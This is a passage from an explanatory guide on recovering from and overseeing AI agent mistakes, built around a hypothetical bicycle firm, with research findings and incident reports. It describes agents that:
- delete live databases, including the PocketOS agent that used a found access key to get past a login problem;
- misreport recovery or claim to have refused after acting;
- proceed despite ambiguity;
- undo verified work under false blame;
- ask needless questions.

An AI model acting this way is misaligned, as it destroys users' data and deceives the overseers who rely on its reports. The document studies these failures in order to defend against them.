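The bicycle firm's table might list two ways to undo a refund, which are to cancel it during the first six hours and to ask the customer to repay it after that. For an email that gives a wrong amount, the table would list sending a correction. An employee should try each entry on a test account, because a payment provider may, for instance, refuse to cancel a refund for part of an order.

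Compensation also helps with jobs that stop halfway. Patil and colleagues propose a guarantee, like that of the database sagas described earlier, that a task either finishes completely or leaves everything as it was. The guarantee holds only if every completed step can be undone, so it fails if a task stops after sending even one email.

### Narrowing the agent's permissions

The first four methods cannot help once information has reached the wrong person. For such cases, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent to actions whose worst outcome the user can tolerate. For example, if a user lets an assistant read her email but not send any, it cannot email the wrong person.

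GoEX decides which logins the agent gets by searching the user's request for the names of services. A request to send a Slack message unlocks the Slack login but not the bank login. The method is crude, since a simple word search could unlock both for "Tell Anna on Slack that the bank has confirmed the transfer", which needs only Slack. Patil and colleagues let developers replace the method, and describe finding the smallest set of permissions for a task as an open problem.

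The bicycle firm's agent needs email to answer customers, but the firm could give it a mailbox that sends only to the address on the order, and a payment login with a £60 limit. Setting up these limits takes time, and some providers don't offer them.

### How far back to go

Once something has gone wrong, the firm could undo everything the agent did and start again, or keep the part that was still right. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for the second option, called earliest-conflict rollback. They designed it for users who revise a request while the agent is working, and it has four steps:

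1. Go through the agent's actions from the beginning, looking only at the compensable and irreversible ones. A language model judges whether each still fits the revised request.
2. Stop at the first action that doesn't fit, and keep everything before it.
3. Undo that action and everything after it, by restoring or compensating where possible. Irreversible actions need a separate fallback.
4. Cut the agent's memory back to the same point, and have it plan the rest of the job again.

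Suppose the agent has read a complaint, looked up the order, noted in the record that the brake pads don't fit, emailed the customer to promise a refund, and entered the refund in the record. The customer then asks for a replacement instead. The email is the first step that conflicts with her request, so the agent keeps the three steps before it, sends a correction, removes the refund entry, and plans the replacement.

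Let *k* be the number of steps the agent keeps. The cost of changing course is

$$C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k),$$

where the first term is the cost of undoing the later steps and the second is the work thrown away. If the first conflict is at step *i*, the rule sets *k* = *i* − 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that no other choice is cheaper under three assumptions:

- The kept steps are acceptable as long as every compensable or irreversible action among them fits the new request.
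- Undoing more steps never costs less.
- Discarding more steps never wastes less work.

This follows because keeping step *i* or any later step would leave a conflict in place, and keeping fewer than *i* − 1 steps can't reduce either cost. The second assumption fails when a single fee covers cancelling a whole booking but each part has its own cancellation fee, because undoing everything may then be cheaper than undoing only some parts.

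The first assumption causes more trouble when the agent has made a mistake. In the two o'clock case, the wrong deletion was restorable because the firm had a backup, so the rule would skip it and the first conflict would be the refund. The deletion would remain, along with the agent's false belief that the two accounts were duplicates, and the agent might well issue the same refund again. After a mistake, the firm should go back to the earliest wrong action or conclusion, whatever its class.

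Zhai and colleagues also undo the steps in the order they happened. Undoing the latest step first is usually safer, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent merged two accounts and then changed the address on the merged account, an employee should reverse the address change before separating the accounts.

They tested the rule on StreamBench, the set of simulated jobs described earlier, using the model DeepSeek-V3. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps. Quality is again scored out of 5, and tokens are the units of text a model processes.

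| Response to the revised request | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality could be chance. But the test favoured the rule, because each revision arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the rule seldom had more than one step to discard. In runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, where revisions could come after all such actions were complete, the rule discarded 2.1 steps and a restart 7.7, which is still a clear saving but a much smaller ratio.

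The rule discarded fewer steps but used about 17% more tokens than a restart. The quality result also didn't hold for every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a restart and 2.08 for ignoring the revision. Zhai and colleagues attribute the weaker results to smaller models being worse at planning the rest of a job after a rollback. The main reason for the bicycle firm to use the rule is therefore that customers would get fewer corrections and cancellations. In the main test, the rule made 0.78 reversals per run, compared with 3.44 for a restart.

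### Restoring the old state can erase later work

A rollback can also destroy work that other people have done since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. The agent edited a file, in some cases a second writer then edited it too, and software tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. One was a merge, which compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version.

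| Later edit by someone else | Put the whole saved file back | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file tested. In further trials, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit. That is a sensible default for the firm too.

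Undoing the agent's work in Git failed when a contributor had committed a change (added it to the project's history) after the agent committed its own. The standard command for undoing the last commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. When the agent committed during an unfinished merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

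In SQLite, a common database program, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased that row. The database then matched its original state, so the recovery would have passed a test that only compared "before" with "after".

A conditional undo worked better. It restored an old value only if the record still contained the value the agent had written. Edits to other rows survived, and the undo did not overwrite later changes to the same row. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a customer's address at 2 a.m. and she corrects it at 8. An employee who restores the old record at 9 may bring back an address she left years ago, while a conditional undo would keep her correction.

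These experiments used small artificial files and databases, with only two examples of each Git and SQLite case, and never had two writers working at the same time. They show ways a recovery can go wrong but don't measure how often that happens.

The same danger is greater with a full backup. If the firm restores last night's database to recover one account, it loses every order placed since. It should restore the backup to a separate place and copy out the one account. Some hosting companies keep the later data when they restore a backup. Railway's documentation for Postgres, another database program, says a restore creates a new storage volume and keeps the old one. But the restore also removes any backups newer than the one restored, so a person who picks too early a date can't then switch to a later backup.

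### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but he tried Replit's rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

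If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could recover with a tool he already had. An agent's statements about recovery may be wrong, like any of its other output. Among the YOLO paper's reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, in one case by making up recovery steps. The firm should write its own recovery instructions and keep them where staff can find them without asking the agent.

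In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Techzine reports that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found an access key and used it to send a single deletion command to Railway, which hosted the company's data. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane's complaint that Railway deleted the storage volume without asking for confirmation.

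Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes two other weaknesses. PocketOS had created the key for routine work on web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so the same command destroyed them. The latest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the protections were missing whether or not the explanation is accurate.

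Railway's account concerns the missing delay. According to the company's blog, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds. The same deletion sent by software took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The two accounts are compatible but emphasize different safeguards.

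Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine wrote that the company couldn't fully recover data from the past few months. But Tom's Hardware reports that the data was recovered, and Business Today notes that Crane later posted that it was. One reply in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to a snapshot that Railway had kept.

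PocketOS had no reason to count on that snapshot. Earlier the same month, another customer had lost a volume and asked for help in the thread *Postgress volume lost*, where a Railway employee replied that a deletion by this command was immediate and permanent. A firm shouldn't rely on a backup that its provider may not have or may not share.

Any one of three preparations would have prevented the loss or made it easy to repair: a key that could only manage domains, a recent backup stored elsewhere, or a delay that covered both routes to deletion.

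### What a tested backup is worth

Suppose that a wrong deletion costs a company $5,000 if the data never comes back, and that a successful recovery costs $40 in staff time. If a tested backup works 95% of the time, the residual loss is

$$0.95 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 5000 = \$288.$$

With an unreliable backup that works half the time, it is

$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 5000 = \$2{,}520.$$

Both companies would tell an auditor they have a backup, but one could lose almost nine times as much as the other from each wrong deletion.

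The 95% has to include the chance that staff notice the mistake before the backup expires.

A few successful tests don't establish that recovery works 95% of the time. A company that has restored its data in 20 out of 20 tests can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above about 86%. It would need 59 successes in a row to be equally confident that the rate is above 95%. Few small firms will run 59 tests, but even one can reveal a fault that would make every recovery fail, such as an expired password or a missing table.

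Under the earlier *p* × *q* × *L* rule, the backup also affects whether the company should ask someone to approve each deletion. Suppose 1% of the agent's proposed deletions are wrong, the approver catches three in four of those, and each request costs $3 of an engineer's time.

| Backup | Residual loss | Loss that asking prevents, per request | Ask at $3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $37.50 | Yes |
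| Works half the time | $2,520 | $18.90 | Yes |
| Works 95% of the time | $288 | $2.16 | No |

Even with the tested backup, asking would be worthwhile at $1 a request, because the 5% of failures account for $250 of the $288.

### Which approval gates a tested undo can replace

The bicycle firm can apply the same reasoning to each gate on its list.

| Gate | Can a tested undo replace it? |
|---|---|
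| Editing a record | Yes, if the software saves the old value and checks for later changes before restoring it |
| Deleting an account | Yes, if the backup is out of the agent's reach, somebody checks in time and no refund or email depends on the deletion |
| Changing files in a separate copy | Yes for each change, but a person still has to approve the release |
| Issuing a large refund | Only while the provider can cancel it, and only if somebody checks before then |
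| Emailing a customer's details or sending out a password | No |
| Deleting backups, shortening recovery periods or widening the agent's own permissions | No, because these actions remove the means of undoing others |

The last row is easy to overlook because changing a backup setting looks routine and does no immediate harm. The agent shouldn't have permission to make such changes, and at a small firm they are rare enough for the owner to make them herself.

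For disclosure, the firm has to act before the information leaves. It can withhold the information from the agent, limit where the agent can send it, or have someone approve the message. Delaying the message helps only if someone reads it before it is sent. An email held in the outbox for seven and a half hours, until 9:30, is private during that time, but if nobody reads it by then, the customer's address still goes to the wrong person.

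## What the agent itself should do before a step it cannot undo

The gates, backups and delays described so far work from outside the agent, and the firm can put them only where somebody foresaw a problem. When no rule covers a risky step, the outcome depends on whether the agent goes ahead, looks for more information, asks somebody, takes a route that staff can reverse, or declines.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

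Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used to train them. It generally favors judgment over fixed rules, so much of its guidance on actions is a list of factors to weigh. One factor is the severity of a possible harm, including whether it can be reversed. The document also says that Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

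This norm concerns harm, so it allows some irreversible actions. An agent can't unsend a routine order confirmation, for example, but sending one hurts no one. The agent has to judge whether an action could do serious harm, and it may lack the facts to do so, as in the two o'clock case, when it believed it was deleting a duplicate.

The table shows how four of the constitution's other norms apply to a chat answer and to the bicycle firm's agent.

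| Norm | In a chat answer | For the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous | Ask, or answer more than one reading | Ask before cancelling either of two orders |
| Point out problems outside the request without necessarily fixing them | Mention a second bug in the user's code | Report two accounts that look like duplicates, and leave them alone |
| Make it clear when help is only partial | Name the part of the question left unanswered | Report that the refund went out but the email failed |
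| Don't deceive | Don't present a guess as a fact | Don't claim to have held back after acting |

Following the second norm could have prevented the two o'clock error, because the customer had written about brake pads and nobody had asked the agent to tidy accounts. Askell and Carlsmith also hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. They consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

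### Why a caveat after the act comes too late

In chat, a model can often handle an ambiguous request by covering several possibilities. Askell and Carlsmith note, for example, that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. But an agent that is unsure which of two orders a customer wants cancelled can't cancel both and let her choose afterwards.

A chat assistant can also guess and say so. If it drafts a reply that begins "I've assumed you mean the brake pads", the employee can correct the assumption before anything happens. An agent that writes the same sentence after cancelling the order is just as honest, but the customer has lost the order unless someone can restore it.

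Declining also becomes harder once a job has begun. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and reported that the rebooking had failed. The user was left with no flight. The agents should have checked for a seat before cancelling, when they could still decline and leave the user with the original flight.

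### "Cancel my order" when two orders match

Suppose Priya Nair emails the bicycle firm to say "cancel my order". She has two open orders, one placed this morning for brake pads and one placed last week for a wheel.

The agent should start by reading both orders, since reading changes nothing and may settle the matter. If it doesn't, the right response depends on what is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks its next action but keeps the task open:

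- If the request lacks a necessary detail, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check, then continues or hands the case to a person.
- If nobody has authorised a high-impact step, it states the consequences and requests explicit approval.

Priya's request doesn't say which order to cancel, so the agent should ask, "Do you want to cancel this morning's brake pads or last week's wheel?" If it only asked for more information, she would have to guess which detail was missing.

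Whether to ask, act or do something else depends on the costs. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she means the brake pads, and the firm faces these invented costs:

- Losing an order she wanted costs £60.
- A question costs £1 in delay and annoyance.
- Holding both orders costs £1.50.
- Having an employee phone her immediately costs £4.

If staff can restore a cancelled order within a day, restoring it costs £2, and there is a 90% chance that she objects in time. If the courier comes in an hour, there is a 50% chance that she hasn't replied by then, and bringing back an unwanted parcel costs £15.

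| What the agent does | Expected cost if the orders leave tomorrow | Expected cost if the courier comes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the brake pads permanently | £12.00 | £13.50 |
| Cancels them, tells her immediately and keeps the order restorable | £1.56 | £3.06 |
| Asks which order she means | £1.00 | £8.50 |
| Holds both orders and asks | £2.50 | £2.50 |
| Declines and passes the request to an employee | £4.00 | £4.00 |

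The £12 in the first row is the 20% chance of a wrong guess multiplied by £60. In the second row, a wrong guess costs an average of 0.9 × £2 + 0.1 × £60 = £7.80, and 20% of that is £1.56.

Asking is least disruptive when there is time to wait. If the courier is due, the agent should hold both parcels, which is safer. Declining makes sense when the sender's answer couldn't settle the question, such as when the email came from an address that matches neither order.

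The agent's confidence matters too. If the orders leave tomorrow and staff can restore a cancelled one, cancelling and telling her is better than asking once the agent is more than about 87% sure. If the cancellation is permanent, the agent has to be more than about 98% sure.

### A standard that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence

An overconfident agent could report 99% every time and never ask. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard that avoids this problem. An instruction *u* takes certain claims for granted, here that only one order fits. Call this set of claims Π(*u*). The agent may take an action only if

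$$\Pi(u) \subseteq S \cup (Q \cap V) \cup D.$$

In words, every claim has to belong to at least one of three groups:

- *S* contains the claims that hold in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed, so the agent has seen that they are true.
- *Q* ∩ *V* contains the claims that the agent has raised with the user (*Q*), where the user has settled the claim in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway (*V*).
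- *D* contains the doubtful claims that the agent has told the user about while someone can still undo the action.

When two orders are on the screen, the agent must either ask Priya or make a cancellation that staff can restore and immediately tell her about its doubt. If the cancellation is permanent, this standard requires the agent to ask even when it is so confident that the cost calculation favours acting. At 99% confidence, acting has an expected cost of 60p and asking costs £1, so asking costs the firm an extra 40p on average if the agent's confidence is accurate. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, asking saves an average of £11.

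### Whether agents know when not to act

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail that made acting right in one and wrong in the other. In one pair, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the task where it should stop, the official register gave 2025 instead.

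A model earned credit for a pair only if it went ahead in the case where it should and explicitly refused or asked a question in the other. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random could score at most 25%.

The average score was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On ambiguous requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3%, and the highest score was 53.3%, by GLM-5.

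Models were usually better at acting than at stopping. On average, they passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were no more likely to stop correctly when an action would change something (58.5%) than when the task asked only for information (61.8%).

The runs in which an agent should have stopped ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
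|---|---|
| The agent refused or asked | 59.9% |
| It took no wrong action but didn't say that it was holding back | 17.8% |
| It went ahead | 19.7% |
| It acted and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The second outcome does no direct harm, but an employee may assume the job is done. The last outcome is the most worrying for the firm, because an employee who reads that the agent held back has no reason to look for damage. It occurred in 115 runs, most often with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (about 10% and 9% of their runs on tasks that involved a change).

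Some agents failed even though they had the relevant information. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

AI models wrote the tasks and environments, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once. Newer models are now available, so the scores are more useful as evidence that models can get better at doing tasks but worse at stopping, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek models did across generations.

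Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace agents' tendency to proceed partly to training and testing. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete a task, and many tests score only the final result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that held back and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

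### Agents that see a second match and act anyway

Zhao and colleagues tested cases like Priya's more directly. They gave agents instructions such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" in 16 different settings and varied what the search showed about a second matching record. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). When two records matched, the instruction didn't specify which one to use, so the agent should have asked.

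| What exists and what the search shows | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist; only the first appears, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two exist; the first appears with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two exist; the first appears with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist; both appear | 20% | 0% |

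Most of the earlier models could report the count when asked, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Few acted after opening the second record, but the models acted in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open it. The newest models always opened the second record when the search count included it. When the search results didn't indicate a second record, they acted about as often as when only one existed.

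That last failure comes from the search tool, because no agent can react to a difference it can't observe. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same whether there is one record or two, the agent is equally likely to act before asking in both cases. Telling the agent to be careful can't fix this, because it would reduce correct cancellations as much as wrong ones.

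What a user says can also mislead the agent. Among the 18 earlier models that acted reliably when there was one match, adding "there is only one" to the request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search count was two. False claims about the record being acted on had the opposite effect. Such claims, for example that an employee whose account was to be deactivated had no projects, lowered the rate from 67% to 28% across 27 earlier models. The agents seem to have checked what users told them about that record but not about other records.

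The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Showing the agent both customers reduced wrong changes to around 5%, but in roughly a third of conversations it revealed one customer's details to the other.

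A better search tool required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. If the customer gave her true street, the tool could not return the wrong account. Agents using it completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The bicycle firm could build the same check into its search, although someone who knows a customer's street could still impersonate her.

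Making an action reversible doesn't guarantee that the agent will disclose its doubts. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a way to restore what they had changed, the models that had held back acted more often. Twelve acted when the search counted a second record, and 11 of them mentioned that record to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The firm's software should therefore send Priya the cancellation notice itself, listing both orders.

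### Agents that undo correct work

An agent can also do harm by giving in to a complaint. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, tested how agents respond when someone falsely blames their finished work for a later problem. In each of the 365 tasks, the work had been verified as correct at the start. The agent could find records supporting the work, but it couldn't reach the systems that held the facts disproving the accusation. It should have left the work alone and asked for the missing evidence.

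In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made a harmful "correction". Stronger models did damage less often, but more of it came after they had cited evidence that the work was sound. Claude Opus 5 cited such evidence and then did damage in 11.5% of its runs.

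The researchers then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four different agent programs. The table pools the results.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule against reversing verified work without new, checkable evidence | 13.2% |
| A gate that blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
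| The same gate, switched on only when the conversation shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the rate of damage by about 72%, and the written rule did almost as well. Even with the gate, about one run in eight ended in damage. All the accusations were false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations for future tests, and the gate might delay repairs that the firm needs. If a customer says her refund went to the wrong account, the agent should check the payment record and pass the case to an employee if the record doesn't settle it.

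### Why Claude Code stops

In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude classified its own reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
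| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last reason is explicitly about approval for an action, though the others can prevent damage too. The PocketOS agent should have stopped and asked for access when it ran into a login problem, instead of using a key it had found.

The increase in stops on complex tasks suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but the rate of stops does not measure whether they come at the right moments. An agent that asked before 100 harmless edits and then deleted a database without asking would also have a high rate. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. To measure timing, researchers would need to know which steps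 called for a stop.

### When more questions are worth having

Frequent questions delay the work and tire the people who answer them, as approval requests do. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, and argue that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

Two models tested in AgentAbstain show the tradeoff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.0% of the tasks on which it should stop and 76.5% of those on which it should act. Gemini 3 Flash passed 43.6% and 91.7%, respectively. Suppose the bicycle firm gets 1,000 requests, 20 of which call for a stop, and the models pass at the same rates. Suppose also that each failure to act is a needless question costing £1, although some of the failures in the test were probably ordinary mistakes.

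| | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stops, out of 20 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Needless questions, out of 980 | 230 | 81 |

The cautious model prevents about seven more mistakes but asks 149 more needless questions, so it is the better choice only when an average mistake costs more than about £21. At the residual losses used earlier, it is better for refunds (£33) but not for edits to a record (£3.90). Training or instructing a model to be more careful with everything would make it ask too many questions about edits.

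A general instruction can have this effect. When Zhao and colleagues told earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised, the share that acted despite a count of two matching records fell from 54% to 9%, but the models also acted less often when only one record matched. Giving one model, gpt-oss-120b, more time to reason had a more selective effect. It opened the second record in over 90% of runs instead of under 10%, and it acted in fewer than 5% of runs when two records matched but in nearly all when one did. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that agents can avoid some questions by looking further.

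### Why the agent's judgment can't be the only safeguard

An agent asks only when it has doubts, and the firm's agent had none at two o'clock. In the experiments, agents sometimes went ahead even after noticing a reason to stop. Their reports can also be false, as in the runs where an agent acted and then claimed to have refused.

Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to carry this responsibility alone. Askell and Carlsmith warn that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. They also write that Claude needn't act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards. The bicycle firm is one of those businesses, so it has to provide some of those safeguards.

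Software can enforce a pause that the model might skip. In a preliminary test across 144 scenarios and seven model families, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions this way, but only 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable.

In the earlier formula for expected loss, a careful agent lowers *p*, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. The wrong actions that remain are mostly ones the agent didn't doubt, so its requests to approve them may sound as confident as its requests to approve correct ones. The firm should therefore base the approval requirement on what an action does, such as deleting an account without a backup, not on how sure the agent sounds.

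## Test whether the oversight catches errors

An employee at the bicycle firm now approves large refunds, unusual emails and deletions of data that has no backup. Her name in the log proves that somebody clicked "allow", but not that she would have noticed a wrong refund. The 75% catch rate in the earlier calculations was invented, and the firm can replace it with a measured one.

Many organisations rely on human reviewers without measuring how well they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which people read about 50. Software picks the 50 and may pick well, but reviewers can't catch errors in the records they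 don't read.

### Five quantities to measure

| Quantity | How the firm calculates it | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong actions stopped, divided by wrong actions proposed | An employee who refuses everything scores 100% |
| Harmless actions refused | Correct actions refused, divided by correct actions proposed | An employee who approves everything has a perfect score |
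| Time to intervene | Time from the agent's action until somebody stops or repairs the effect | A quick decision may be wrong |
| Workload | Share of actions that a person reviews, and minutes spent on each | Reviewing nothing costs least |
| Success of recovery | Share of wrong actions that staff put right completely, and the cost | It leaves out errors that nobody finds |

The first two belong together. If the employee simply becomes stricter, she catches more errors and also refuses more correct actions. Psychologists separate strictness from the ability to tell good from bad with a measure called *d′*:

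$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(q) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

Here *q* is the share of errors caught, *f* is the share of correct actions refused, and Φ⁻¹ converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer can't tell errors from correct actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a short description caught 45% of unsafe actions and refused 8% of legitimate ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.3. With the consequence statement, they caught 76% and refused 14%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. The consequence statement therefore seems to have made people better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, as well as stricter.

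Pistillo and colleagues measure response time by adding the delays from the action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A firm that timed only the first two delays would have missed most of the total. A surge of alarms lengthens the wait for review. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 alarms would take nearly two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

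Speed can also improve without better detection, as happened with the new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 requests a month, the first would need 96 more reviews than the second.

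To test recovery, the same paper recommends counting the effects that remain after a restoration and measuring their cost. If the firm corrects an address in its records after the parcel has gone to the old one, the recovery has failed even though the record is now right. Zhu and Cai found that published evidence for agents' ability to act is more convincing than the evidence for recovery, so the firm should rehearse its own recoveries.

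The table omits the reviewer's confidence because it is a poor measure of whether the reviewer caught the errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

### How to plant errors

To learn how many errors the employee misses, the firm has to know which actions are wrong, and the simplest way is to insert some wrong actions itself. Other fields already do this. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. In *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests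 a form of "mystery shopping" that uses misleading information.

AI companies have tested their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. (Anthropic's planted commands, described earlier, tested users approving a coding agent's requests.)

The errors should cover every class of action, because different parts of the oversight should catch them.

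| Class | Planted error | What should catch it | How the firm keeps it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect | The agent reads the account of a customer who never wrote in | Weekly review of the log | The customer is invented |
| Restorable | The agent changes the address on an unshipped order to an old one | Morning check of edits | The order is invented and the warehouse never receives it |
| Compensable | The agent proposes a £600 refund after the refund period has ended | Approval gate | The payment software runs in test mode |
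| Irreversible | The agent drafts an email containing another customer's address | Approval gate | Both customers are invented and the mail server discards the message |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect realistic errors from the firm's past mistakes and near misses, including some that look entirely routine.
2. Build a complete case around each one, with the evidence where an employee would find it in a real case.
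3. Block the effect with software that the agent can't change, then approve every planted action once as a trial to check that nothing happens.
4. Mix the cases into ordinary work at unpredictable times, together with some correct actions that look similar.
5. Record the decision and how long it took, and tell the employee soon afterwards.
6. Change one part of the design, such as the wording of the request, and repeat with new cases of similar difficulty, randomly divided between the old design and the new.

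The firm should insert the errors before its automated checks, not just into the employee's queue. Suppose it plants 50 errors, the software sends 40 of them to her, and she stops 28. She caught 70% of the errors she saw, but the whole process caught only 56%. Improving her screen can't help her catch the other ten, because the software never sent them to her.

### What 20 planted errors can show

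Suppose the employee catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. If *n* is the number of errors, *q̂* the measured share and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for her true rate:

$$\frac{\hat q + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Errors caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
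| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

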